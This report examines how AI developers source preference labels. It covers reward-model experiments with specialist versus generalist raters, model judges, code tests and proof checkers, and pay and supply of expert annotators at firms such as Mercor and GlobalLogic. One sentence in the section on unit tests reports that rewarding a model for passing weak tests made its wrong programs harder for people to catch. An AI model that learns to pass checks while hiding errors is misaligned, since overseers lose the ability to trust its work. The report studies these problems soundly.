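Wang and colleagues trained the same starting model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, on different subsets. They then measured how often each reward model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one on two tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. RM-Bench also varies the answers' length and formatting. It counts a comparison as hard if the incorrect answer is longer or more elaborately formatted, and as easy if the correct answer is.

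| Training labels | RM-Bench, overall | RM-Bench, code | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBench, overall | JudgeBench, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General only | 77.1% | 63.1% | 67.5% | 69.7% | 59.5% |
| STEM only | 78.4% | 68.5% | 70.1% | 68.9% | 66.7% |
| Code only | 73.5% | 65.5% | 52.2% | 72.0% | 54.8% |
| Multilingual only | 82.4% | 66.8% | 80.0% | 69.4% | 59.5% |
| General, STEM and code | 79.9% | 69.3% | 71.1% | 73.7% | 66.7% |
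| All four | 78.5% | 66.1% | 71.9% | 68.9% | 71.4% |

The code-only model, trained on labels from experienced programmers, scored lower than the general-only model on JudgeBench's coding questions but higher on RM-Bench's code section. The JudgeBench result is weak evidence against routing because the coding test is tiny. All its scores are multiples of 1/42, which suggests that it has 42 pairs and that the code-only model got 23 right and the general-only model 25.

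The results from combined label sets are a little more informative. When the researchers left the code labels out of the full mix, the JudgeBench coding score stayed at 71.4% and the RM-Bench code score rose from 66.1% to 68.4%. When they left out the STEM labels instead, the JudgeBench coding score fell to 61.9%. So the programmers' labels didn't measurably improve the model's ability to recognise correct code, though the scientists' labels may have helped.

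Wang and colleagues suggest that the style instructions are responsible. Both tests score programs only on correctness, and the RM-Bench solutions often lack comments, but the raters were told to judge readability too. The code-only model's other results fit this explanation. It had the highest score of all on RM-Bench's easy comparisons, 94.0%, and was close to guessing on the hard ones. It had evidently learned to favour the longer or better formatted answer. A company that wants readable code may be happy with these labels, but it would need another way to find out whether the code works.

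Length also helps explain why the multilingual model led on RM-Bench. Its accuracy fell by only 6.4 points when the wrong answer became longer, while the model trained on the three English subsets lost almost 25. The English model was ahead on easy comparisons, by 92.1% to 86.5%. The multilingual raters had judged shorter answers and tended to express weaker preferences, either of which might have made the model less sensitive to length. RM-Bench covers chat, mathematics, code and safety but not the quality of writing in other languages, so the result provides little evidence about the value of fluent raters.

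The scores also do not match the raters' subjects. The code-only model scored 74.0% on JudgeBench's knowledge questions, compared with 63.0% for the STEM-only model.

These experiments don't isolate the effect of expertise, because the subsets also differ in their queries, instructions and sometimes vendors. The fairest comparison is between the general and STEM subsets, which share a vendor, a source of queries and nearly all their instructions. The STEM labels produced about equally good reward models with roughly a quarter as many comparisons. Each specialist label may have been more useful, but it could also be that 4,918 general labels would have been enough, or that scientific queries are better training material whoever rates them. Separating these explanations would require general annotators to rate a sample of the STEM queries.

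The reward models' scores also poorly predicted how well they worked when Wang and colleagues used them to train a chatbot. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries, the chatbot began at 62.4. It reached 87.0 with the English reward model, 80.7 with a reward model from the HelpSteer2 project, and only 69.8 with the multilingual reward model, which had led on RM-Bench. But the training runs used different queries and numbers of steps (430 for the English reward model and 90 for the multilingual one). Language models also graded the answers, and they may share the English reward model's tendency to favor longer answers.

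### Training on both groups' labels for the same items

MultiPref would allow a direct test because crowdworkers and experts labelled the same pairs. A researcher could train one reward model on each group's labels and compare the two on questions with known answers. Jha did not run this test, and few other datasets would support it. Jha had to rule out PRISM, in which no two people rated the same item, and the standard release of HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify the raters.

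The closest experiment comes from an older task, extracting information from biomedical texts. *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (Yang, Tar and colleagues, 2019) used labels from both experts and lay people, and trained a model to predict how difficult each item was to annotate. It found that sending the items with high predicted difficulty to experts was effective. Leaving those items out of the training data also improved the final model slightly, and giving them less weight improved it further.

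The second finding means that if lay labels on hard items are bad enough, a developer gains by discarding them. An expert's label is then useful only if it improves the model more than leaving the item out would. Yang and colleagues found the experts' labels better than the crowd's, but their task was extracting facts from a text, which leaves less room for taste than choosing between two chatbot answers. Discarding hard items also leaves a chatbot untrained on hard medical questions that it will still have to answer.

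### Choosing which pairs go to people

A language model can label a pair for far less money than a person can, so the alternative to hiring an expert can now be a model instead of a non-expert. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, a 2025 position paper on automatic evaluation, argues that existing models already rate better than non-experts in many cases, so only the best human labels can still improve them.

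*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites earlier studies for this claim but does not test it on specialist queries. If the claim is right, developers must often choose between a model and a specialist, and generalists have little left to do.

Miranda describes how the researchers on Hybrid Preferences, the project for which the Allen Institute for AI built MultiPref, trained reward models on different mixtures of human and GPT-4 labels and scored each model on RewardBench. For each mixture, they also counted how many of the human-labelled pairs had particular features, such as a long prompt or two very similar answers. They then fitted a quadratic regression to predict the RewardBench score from these counts. Its squared terms can represent diminishing returns, for instance if the first thousand long prompts sent to people help more than the next thousand. Finally, they used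 the regression to predict scores for many new mixtures without training reward models on them, and chose the mixture with the highest predicted score.

On MultiPref, a mixture with about 37% human labels produced a better reward model than human labels alone. Miranda reports similar patterns on other datasets, including HelpSteer2. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex requests. The suggested reason is that a model can handle simple prompts, while the most complex ones may be as hard for people as for the model. If so, the most complex prompts are where a specialist is most needed, but the method only decides whether a person or a model labels each prompt, not which person.

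RewardBench probably overstates how good the mixtures of human and GPT-4 labels are. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-4's judgments determined the preferred response in some of the benchmark's pairs, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's labels. Replacing human labels with GPT-4's could therefore raise the score without making the labels more accurate.

### Finding the model's mistakes

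*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) looks for individual pairs that a model has mislabelled, whereas Hybrid Preferences looks for a good mixture. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. The method then sorts the pairs by how far the reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. A large positive gap means the label fits a pattern found across the data, while a gap near zero or below means the label is doubtful.

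The method automatically reverses the labels with the most negative gaps and sends the next most doubtful pairs to people. A new reward model then trains on the human labels and the more confident machine labels. Each human label appears four times in the training data so that the machine labels don't outweigh the human ones. After several rounds, the final reward model labels the whole dataset.

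Xu and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations with an assistant, and TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. With human labels on 6% of the HH-RLHF pairs, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. With human labels on 7% of TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. Without human labels, repeated rounds hardly improved the reward model.

The experiments used human labels from existing datasets and collected no new ones. The researchers trained a reward model on the original labels, reversed the labels that conflicted with its predictions (25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR), and treated the result as the truth. The accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with these altered labels, which are more consistent than real raters' choices and so easier to match.

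They also trained chatbots on each set of labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each chatbot's answers from before and after this training.

| Labels used for training | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling a random 6–7% | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling the doubtful 6–7% | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
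| Human labels after the reversals | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing the pairs mattered more than adding human labels. The original human labels were barely better than GPT-4o's, and the raters who gave them had no specialist qualifications, as far as the paper shows.

 By the account of Wang and colleagues, HH-RLHF is among the early datasets that relied on crowdworkers or volunteers with limited quality control.

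The method can miss consistent labeling errors on specialist queries. Suppose GPT-4o consistently prefers well-written answers about gabapentin, even when they give the wrong dose. The reward model learns the same preference and scores the wrong answers confidently, so those pairs end up at the trusted end of the list and no pharmacist sees them. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample from that end before the first round, but it is less than 0.1% of the data. The check would expose a model that got the whole task wrong, but probably not one that was wrong about a single drug.

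### Sending experts the items on which models disagree

Disagreement between several models is another sign that an item needs a person. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, had six models label 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions according to a codebook, a set of written definitions of teaching strategies. They measured disagreement on each remark as

D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ 6

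where p is the share of models that chose a given label. D is 0 if all six models agree and 1 if they choose six different labels. A three-to-three split gives 0.39, and an even split among three labels gives 0.61.

Experts then labelled some of the remarks that had drawn strong disagreement and explained their reasoning, and a model used the explanations to rewrite the codebook. With the new version, the models' combined labels matched the experts' on 64.9% of test remarks, compared with 57.8% for a codebook that experts had spent six months revising in the usual way. When experts instead answered general questions about the disputed definitions, the match was 60.5%. Methods that rewrote the instructions without expert input did worse than the original codebook.

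The experts' few hours of work went into rules that the models could apply to thousands of other remarks, a much better use of their time than labeling remarks one by one. Still, the models were wrong on about a third of the remarks, and classifying a tutor's remark is a different task from choosing between two answers.

Models may disagree because an item is ambiguous, in which case an expert may not be able to settle it either. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), 13 models, 165 crowdworkers and the three researchers, all doctoral students, classified texts from 14 political science studies. The models disagreed most on the texts that also divided the researchers. When the researchers clarified a vague codebook, both people and models agreed more. A developer who finds a cluster of disputed items should therefore check the instructions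 before paying for more expert labels.

Neither study solves the problem of mistakes that all the models share, since D is 0 on those items. To guard against them, the developer can also send experts a random sample of the undisputed items. If the experts find no mistakes in 300 items, the developer can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Each cluster needs its own sample, because an average over the whole log could hide a high error rate in drug dosing.

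### How well models rate in specialist fields

Nakamura and colleagues found that recent models agreed with the doctoral students about as often as the students agreed with one another, and more often than crowdworkers did. The students were trained in political science, but everyone worked from the same written definitions. A rater judging a chatbot's medical advice often needs knowledge that isn't in the instructions.

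*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), an earlier study, tested that situation more directly. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compared pairs of answers to 25 prompts in their field. Ten lay people per field and GPT-4 made the same comparisons. GPT-4 did so both with ordinary instructions and with instructions to act as an expert.

| Raters compared with GPT-4 | Agreement, ordinary instructions | Agreement, told to act as an expert |
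|---|---|---|
| Dietitians | 64% | 68% |
| Lay people, dietetics | 80% | 76% |
| Psychologists | 60% | 64% |
| Lay people, mental health | 80% | 76% |

GPT-4's choices were closer to the lay people's than to the experts' in both fields. The experts' explanations suggest why. GPT-4 tended to treat a more detailed answer as a clearer one, whereas the psychologists worried that too much detail would overwhelm a client. It also overlooked some advice that experts considered harmful, such as suggesting a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert brought its choices closer to the experts', but by only one prompt out of 25 in each field.

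With so few prompts, the exact percentages are unreliable, and GPT-4 is now an old model. But Jha found a similar lean in 2026 with three newer models, which agreed with MultiPref's crowdworkers 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with its experts. This may be because the models' own training labels came mostly from crowdworkers, though Jha could not test that explanation. The lean was smallest in the model least affected by the order of the two answers, so it may shrink as models improve. All three models still changed their preferred answer on 24% to 45% of pairs when the answers swapped places, so a developer should always run such a judge in both orders.

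A model's reliability can also vary widely within a profession. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, compared six models with experts' agreed labels on five tasks in finance, law and biomedicine. GPT-4o matched the experts on 84.5% of items in one legal dataset and 44.5% in another. Asking models to reason step by step usually made little difference or lowered accuracy. Letting three models discuss their labels helped, but one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rarely changed its labels even when the others were right. Stronger models have replaced all of these, so current accuracy is probably higher. The variation between tasks is still a reason to test a judge on each query cluster rather than approve it for "law" as a whole.

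Cheap machine labels also make experts harder to justify. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time and costs almost nothing. The 85% expert from the earlier example, who charges 10 units, is worthwhile only if a correct label is worth more than 100 units (10 / 0.10), compared with 36 when the alternative was a generalist. If the model is right only 55% of the time on dosing questions, the threshold for those questions falls to about 33 (10 / 0.30). The case for an expert therefore depends on the model's accuracy in that cluster, which a developer can't learn from how often the model agrees with generalists.

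### Tests for code and proof checkers for mathematics

For some queries, a program can check the answer. Wang and colleagues point out that developers already train models with automatic checks in mathematics, logic and competitive programming, but still need human feedback where nothing can verify an answer.

A unit test runs a piece of code on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. For the concurrency bug, a test could have two threads each add 1 to the shared counter 10,000 times and check that it ends at 20,000. An answer that fails is wrong, however convincing its explanation, but a wrong answer may still pass. If a bad fix leaves the counter too low in 1% of runs, 100 runs will miss the fault 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and 500 runs less than 1% of the time. Someone has to know that this kind of fault is intermittent and choose the number of runs accordingly. Weak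 tests can also do harm in training. Wen and colleagues found that rewarding a model for writing programs that passed two simple tests made its wrong programs harder for people to catch.

Developers can also create pairs whose winner they know in advance. *RightDiff* (2026) describes a reward model whose training data included HelpSteer3's human labels and Code-Preference-Pairs, a dataset that pairs correct programs with versions containing planted bugs. The dataset's makers removed clues such as comments that mention an error, so a model can't find the winner from style alone. Combining the two datasets could add the information about correctness that HelpSteer3's code labels lack, although planted bugs may not resemble the mistakes chatbots make.

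Lean is a programming language that checks proofs as tests check code, but more completely. A mathematician or a model writes both the theorem and its proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem as written follows from the stated assumptions. Fatigue and a confident tone don't affect the check, and the kernel would reject a proof that omitted a necessary condition.

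But Lean can't check whether the theorem is the one the user needed. Suppose a student asks why a proof may swap a limit and an integral. A chatbot could supply a Lean proof that the swap is valid for uniformly convergent functions on a bounded interval. If the student's integral runs to infinity, that theorem doesn't apply, and the answer would mislead the student even though the proof is correct. For example, let the nth function equal 1/n from 0 to n and 0 everywhere else. These functions converge uniformly to 0, but each has an integral of 1, so the limit of the integrals is 1 and the integral of the limit is 0.

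Tests of code have the same gap. If the counter in the user's program is too low because the program should never have shared it between threads, a fix can pass every test and still solve the wrong problem. The tests also don't measure whether the explanation would help the user avoid repeating the mistake.

A checker therefore changes what the developer should pay people to do. A mathematician can compare a formal theorem with the student's question much faster than they can check a long proof. Once the checker and the mathematician have established that the explanation is correct, students at the right level may be the best judges of whether it helps. Software can do much less of the checking for the dosing and tenancy questions. It could compare a dose of gabapentin with a published table, but a pharmacist would still have to decide which row applied to the patient.

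## Market data and company reports: what experts cost and how few there are

The earlier examples assumed that an expert's label costs ten times as much as a generalist's. Published pay figures allow a rough check, but most come from recruiters, who want applicants, and from job boards, which depend on recruiters' listings. News outlets largely repeat the same numbers. The figures therefore show what companies offered more reliably than what raters earned.

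### Advertised maximums and ordinary offers

In October 2026, PYMNTS relayed a Bloomberg report of hourly offers as high as $400 for a civil rights attorney, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and $120 for software engineers. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) compared these with an average of $110 that month at Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits experts for AI developers. EconoTimes added that listings don't show how common such work is or how steadily anyone can get it.

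CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* described two Mercor listings from 2026, one offering psychiatry experts up to $350 an hour and the other offering generalists $50 an hour to check AI search results for errors. Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟* reported that some listings in the same market offered venture capital partners up to $1,000 an hour.

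Two other sources are closer to ordinary offers. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, from the Swedish business site Dagens PS, gives the pay ranges that Mercor advertises to whole professions. The job board AITraining.jobs calculates each platform's median advertised rate in *The AI Training Rate Card*. The last column below shows the lowest and highest of those medians for 7 November to 4 December 2026.

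| Field | Advertised maximum | Mercor's range for the profession | Lowest and highest platform median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | $350 (psychiatry) | $110–250 | $37 and $180 |
| Law | $400 (civil rights) | $60–150 | $20 and $141 |
| Finance | $1,000 (venture capital partner) | $60–180 | $18 and $180 |
| Software | $120 | Not given | $30 and $110 |

The best-paying platform's median for law is about a third of the $400 maximum. Pay differs between platforms partly because they hire in different places, and "law" may cover both students and senior litigators. For mathematics and science jobs open to US residents, the median across all platforms was $90.

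Reported averages also vary by source. Dagens PS found an average of $111 on Mercor's website, while Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Fast Company that it was about $125. Mercor also compiled salary data that put the industry-wide average for AI trainers at $31, and the contrast with its own pay helps it recruit.

The price ratio depends mostly on which generalists the developer would otherwise hire. A physician at $180 an hour, the middle of Mercor's range, costs 3.6 times as much as a $50 generalist. But generalists who rated Google's AI products for the contractor GlobalLogic started at $16 in 2025, which makes the same physician 11 times as expensive. The ten-to-one ratio is therefore realistic for low-paid generalists but too high for the ones Mercor recruits.

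Pay data for low-resource languages is much harder to find. The nearest figure comes from *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’* (Angelo, 2026), which reported in January that Mercor offered as little as $10 an hour to "bilingual experts" and as much as $150 to finance experts. Advertised rates for language work can be misleading. Dagens PS cites a Finnish broadcaster's report from April that a company promised at least €26 an hour for labelling in Swedish, while workers on LinkedIn described pay as low as €3.

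Swedish has plenty of text and many speakers who work online, so neither figure is much of a guide to Hausa. A rate of $10 doesn't prove that raters are plentiful, since it may reflect low local wages or a common language pair. A developer hiring a clinician who reads Hausa would have to compete with hospitals for that person's time.

### What $100,000 buys

Hourly pay becomes a cost per item as follows:

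cost per item = hourly pay × minutes per comparison / 60 × raters per item

The table assumes three raters per item, the minimum in HelpSteer3-Preference. It uses Mercor's $50 rate for generalists and the midpoints of Mercor's ranges for lawyers ($105) and physicians ($180).

| Raters | Items at 5 minutes per comparison | Items at 15 minutes | Items at 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalists | 8,000 | 2,667 | 1,333 |
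| Lawyers | 3,810 | 1,270 | 635 |
| Physicians | 2,222 | 741 | 370 |

Five minutes might be enough to compare two short answers. Specialists who compared paragraph-length answers for Xu, Song and colleagues needed 15 to 30 minutes per question, and graders in *GDPval* took more than an hour. At an hour per comparison, $100,000 buys only 185 items from physicians.

Checking time can affect cost as much as the choice of rater. Three physicians who take five minutes each cost $45 per item, only slightly more than the $37.50 for three generalists who take 15 minutes each. If a generalist needs half an hour to look up what a physician can judge in five minutes, the physician's label costs less, $15 compared with $25. On questions as hard as those in GPQA, the generalist's extra time would improve accuracy very little.

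Specialists are sometimes slower because they find more to check. In the study by Popov and colleagues, professional translators took two and a half times as long per passage as the other Russian speakers. A developer should therefore time both groups on a sample of each query cluster before comparing prices. If both take 15 minutes, a physician's label costs $32.50 more than a generalist's. Under the earlier decision rule and accuracies, the extra cost is worthwhile when a correct label is worth more than $130.

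The developer also pays the vendor's margin, which can be estimated from Mercor's own numbers. Dagens PS reports that Mercor's gross revenue was running at $2 billion a year in June 2026 and that it paid experts more than $4 million a day, or about $1.46 billion a year. Clients would then pay up to $1.37 for each dollar that reaches an expert. At that markup, physicians could label 541 items instead of 741 at 15 minutes per comparison, before the developer discards any bad work.

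Much of the advertised work isn't preference labelling. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on Mercor's workers, describes a project in which several hundred people wrote questions for a chatbot, an ideal answer to each and a detailed list of what made that answer ideal, with each task taking hours.

Having experts write rubrics for generalists to apply can still be cheaper than having experts rate every answer. Suppose a physician spends three hours writing a rubric, at a cost of $540, and generalists then use it to check answers in five minutes each, at $4.17 per answer. If the physician judged the answers directly, each would take 15 minutes and cost $45. The rubric therefore saves money from the 14th answer onwards. A developer who wants one label on each of many different queries would never have that many answers to the same query, but one who trains a model on many attempts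 at the same query would reach 14 quickly.

### How short the supply is

According to Dagens PS, Foody says AI developers want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply. He sells that work, so he has a reason to describe it as scarce. The claim also doesn't include a price, and a developer who would hire four times as many physicians at $110 an hour might not do so at $250.

Rising pay fits the claim. Angelo reported average pay of $86 at Mercor in January 2026, and by October it had risen 28% to $110. Some of the increase could come from a change in the mix of work, for instance if Mercor took on more doctors and fewer writers.

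Mercor's recruitment also follows its clients' priorities, which may not match what chatbot users ask about. Gold reports in *This doctor is training AI to do her job* that Mercor hires software engineers most, followed by experts in finance, medicine and law. A shortage of investment bankers, for example, would raise the average wage without making it harder to find someone to judge an answer about tenancy.

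Applicants are plentiful. *Humans in the machine* (bianet, 2026) reports that Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of them. There can still be a shortage of experts, because most applicants may lack the skills clients want, or the company may be unable to tell quickly who has them.

### Screening, and raters who use AI

Mercor first screens every candidate with a 20-minute video interview conducted by AI software, according to Contrary Research, which writes about companies for investors. At an acceptance rate of 1.5%, hiring 100 raters means interviewing about 6,700 people, which would take human interviewers more than 2,200 hours.

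A low acceptance rate doesn't guarantee that the accepted annotators are qualified. Suppose 1% of applicants are qualified, and the interview passes 90% of these and 1% of everyone else. The company then accepts 1.9% of applicants, and slightly more than half of them are unqualified. It needs further evidence, such as a licence check or test questions in the subject. The workers in the Chinese feature had to agree to a background check, but that doesn't show whether someone can judge a drug dose.

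Qualified people can also hand in work that isn't their own. Mercor makes contractors install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique AI. A company spokeswoman said it had caught some of them doing so, according to a January 2026 Wall Street Journal story that Mint ran as *Job seekers find a new source of income*. She didn't say how many, and there seems to be no reliable public figure for false credentials either.

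Pasted-in AI judgments are worse than ordinary carelessness in that two raters who consult the same model will tend to make the same mistakes. The developer then sees high agreement and pays expert prices for machine labels. Strict enforcement also carries a risk, because software can flag the wrong person. Dagens PS mentions a worker who denies cheating but lost an account and $3,000 in unpaid earnings after being accused of it.

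### Why higher pay brings only a few more hours

Licensed professionals usually have another job. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reported that Melania Poonacha, a hospital doctor in San Francisco, works 10 hours a week for Mercor. She does this on her days off from the hospital, where she works 50 to 60 hours a week, according to El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*.

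Mercor's totals suggest that such short hours are normal. At $111 an hour, $4 million a day pays for about 252,000 hours of work a week, or a little over eight hours for each of the 30,000 professionals the company says are active in a given week. The figures come from different months, and some contractors work 40 hours or more while others do very little.

In the earlier example of 100,000 queries, 1,500 health queries needed a specialist. If three physicians judged each one, at 15 minutes per comparison, the work would take 1,125 physician-hours. To finish within a typical six-week contract, a developer would need 19 physicians each working 10 hours a week, and far more if every query had to go to the right specialty.

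Raising the rate attracts some professions more than others. A school social worker told El Cronista that 20 hours of AI training now pays as much as 40 hours in her job. By contrast, a doctor in the Dagens PS article said his hourly pay at Mercor matched what he earned as a physician. For him, the work is a way to earn more in his limited spare time.

The work is also irregular. One contractor, whom the Chinese feature calls Katya, was saving to rent a flat when she joined a project that stopped two days later and was soon cancelled. Experts can also end demand for their specialty by improving the model. A speech and language consultant told reporters that the model needed far less of her help after a few weeks of her corrections, according to Al Bayan. A practicing lawyer can't easily rearrange their work around such contracts.

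Confidentiality puts off some professionals and limits what others can contribute. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) describes contractors' non-disclosure agreements as hefty. Job postings often don't name the AI developer. One academic told the Wall Street Journal that she read Mercor's contract as giving away rights to her existing and future papers. Mercor says the contract covers only material a worker chooses to use on a project.

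Professionals also have duties to their own clients and employers. A lawyer can't use a client's file to show what a good answer contains, though such files may hold the most useful examples. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, a TechCrunch report, describes Mercor's efforts to stop contractors from passing on trade secrets and adds that this is hard to do in practice.

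Some people are uneasy about training a possible replacement. A video editor told the Wall Street Journal that she jokes with friends about training AI to take her job, and that co-workers feel the same but see few alternatives. Others aren't worried. An anaesthetist told CBS News that someone still has to insert the breathing tube. But all of these people had accepted the work, and reporters rarely interview those who turned it down, so nobody knows how many experts this fear keeps away.

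### Google's contractor and the end of skipping

When qualified raters are expensive or busy, a company can give specialist queries to whoever is available. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that Hitachi-owned GlobalLogic had relayed a new rule from Google to the people who rated the Gemini chatbot's answers.

Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that under the old rule, raters skipped prompts for which they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)." The new rule was "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge," and raters had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they did not know the field.

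Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* reports that raters could still skip a task only if the prompt or answer was missing or contained harmful material that required a special consent form. A rater with no scientific training could no longer skip a question about cardiology.

One rater objected that "the point of skipping was to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better". Google replied that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but in aggregate help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the change would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters would judge only what they understood.

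This reply answers part of the objection. If Google uses only the average ratings, many individual mistakes may cancel out, as they did when Jha ranked chatbots with crowdworkers' labels instead of experts'. But mistakes that all favour confident writing won't cancel out if a new version of Gemini writes more confidently than the old one. Google could then mistake a worse version for an improvement and release it, even if it never used the ratings as training data.

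It is also hard for raters to judge only the parts they understand, because one flaw can affect their scores on unrelated criteria, as Hosking and colleagues found. The notes could help if Google used them to send the flagged answers to specialists, but the news reports don't mention whether it did.

Later reporting suggests that misrouting continued. In September 2025 the Guardian published interviews with 10 current and former GlobalLogic workers. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces them in full. Generalist raters at the company started at $16 an hour and "super raters" at $21. The super raters include small groups of specialists, some with doctorates in physics, but most of the early recruits were teachers. Fraizer (2025), in The Nation, describes one of the first 25 super raters, who had spent almost a decade in elementary schools.

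A super rater told the Guardian that he got several questions a day he was not qualified to handle. He recently had to check the accuracy of one answer on astrophysics and another on mathematics, with "no knowledge" of either. Another worker, a writer by profession, had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer.

One rater's time limit for reading, fact-checking and rating answers of roughly 500 words each also fell from 30 minutes per task to 15. At $21 an hour, that cuts the pay per task from $10.50 to $5.25, while 15 minutes of a physician's time at the Mercor rate costs $45. Raters who disagreed met to reach a consensus, and one worker said the more domineering of the two would bully the other into changing their answers, so a specialist could be pressured into dropping a correct objection.

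These accounts are good evidence that misrouting happens. They also suggest that it happens because experts cost several times as much, supervisors push for speed, and people with a broad title such as "super rater" differ widely in what they know. Ten interviews can't establish how often it happens, and people with grievances may be more willing to talk to a reporter.

The interviews also don't measure the harm to Gemini. Google changed its models, data and training methods during the same period, so nobody can attribute a better or worse medical answer to the skipping rule. To find out, Google would need to have specialists re-rate a sample of the flagged answers and check whether the corrected labels led it to train or choose a different model.

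### xAI replaces generalists with specialists

On 12 September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI laid off at least 500 of the people who trained its chatbot Grok, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. They made up about a third of the annotation team, and staff had taken skills tests just before the cuts, The Decoder reported. The company told them by email that "we no longer need most generalist AI tutor positions", according to The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025). The next day xAI promised to expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold.

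xAI recruited accountants, finance experts, scientists and comedians from January 2026 but had paused this hiring by June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). Unlike rivals that rely on outside contractors, xAI was building its own team. Sources told Bloomberg that the personnel department could not keep up with the number of applicants and that the pause would probably be temporary (Bhowmik, 2026, *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’*). The head of training in medicine, law and science had left in April.

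It is unclear whether xAI reached its tenfold target. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reports that the team included "hundreds of experts" a few days after news of the pause, but the number of specialists at the start isn't public.

xAI said that its specialist tutors were "adding huge value" but did not publish a comparison of Grok trained on their work with Grok trained on the generalists' work. The change is evidence of what xAI's managers believed, though it may also have been a way to cut costs. The pause is more informative for a developer who plans to hire experts directly, because it suggests that checking experts can limit hiring as much as finding them does.

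### OpenAI's physicians

*Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes OpenAI's standing network for health queries, which has more than 260 physicians across 60 countries, 49 languages and 26 specialties. By June 2026 they had reviewed more than 700,000 sample answers, up from 600,000 in January. A spokesperson told the trade publication Becker's that many of them had also worked on the HealthBench test (*The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI*).

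The physicians judge whether an answer is accurate, clear and suitably cautious, and whether the chatbot should ask for more information or send the user to a doctor. OpenAI turns their comments into rubrics, which it can apply to many more answers than the physicians could read. Unlike Google, OpenAI says its experts' feedback has "directly informed model training".

Seven hundred thousand reviews come to about 2,700 per physician. At five minutes each, that is 225 hours of work per person, which a busy doctor could fit in over about two years. At 15 minutes each, it would be about 670 hours. If OpenAI paid $180 an hour, the reviews would have cost between $10.5 million and $31.5 million. A large developer can afford that, but a small one would have to limit reviews to a few kinds of health query.

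OpenAI reports that physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, higher on every criterion than answers other physicians had written without AI but with unlimited time and internet access. It also reports that, in ordinary use, the share of health answers with a suspected factual error fell by 71% in two months. OpenAI credits both better models and physicians' work, but it did not train a version without their feedback, so these results don't measure how much the physicians contributed.

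A network of 260 physicians also cannot match every question to someone with the right language and specialty. Forty-nine languages and 26 specialties make 1,274 combinations. Even if each physician spoke three of the languages and no two covered the same combination, more than a third of the combinations would have no physician.
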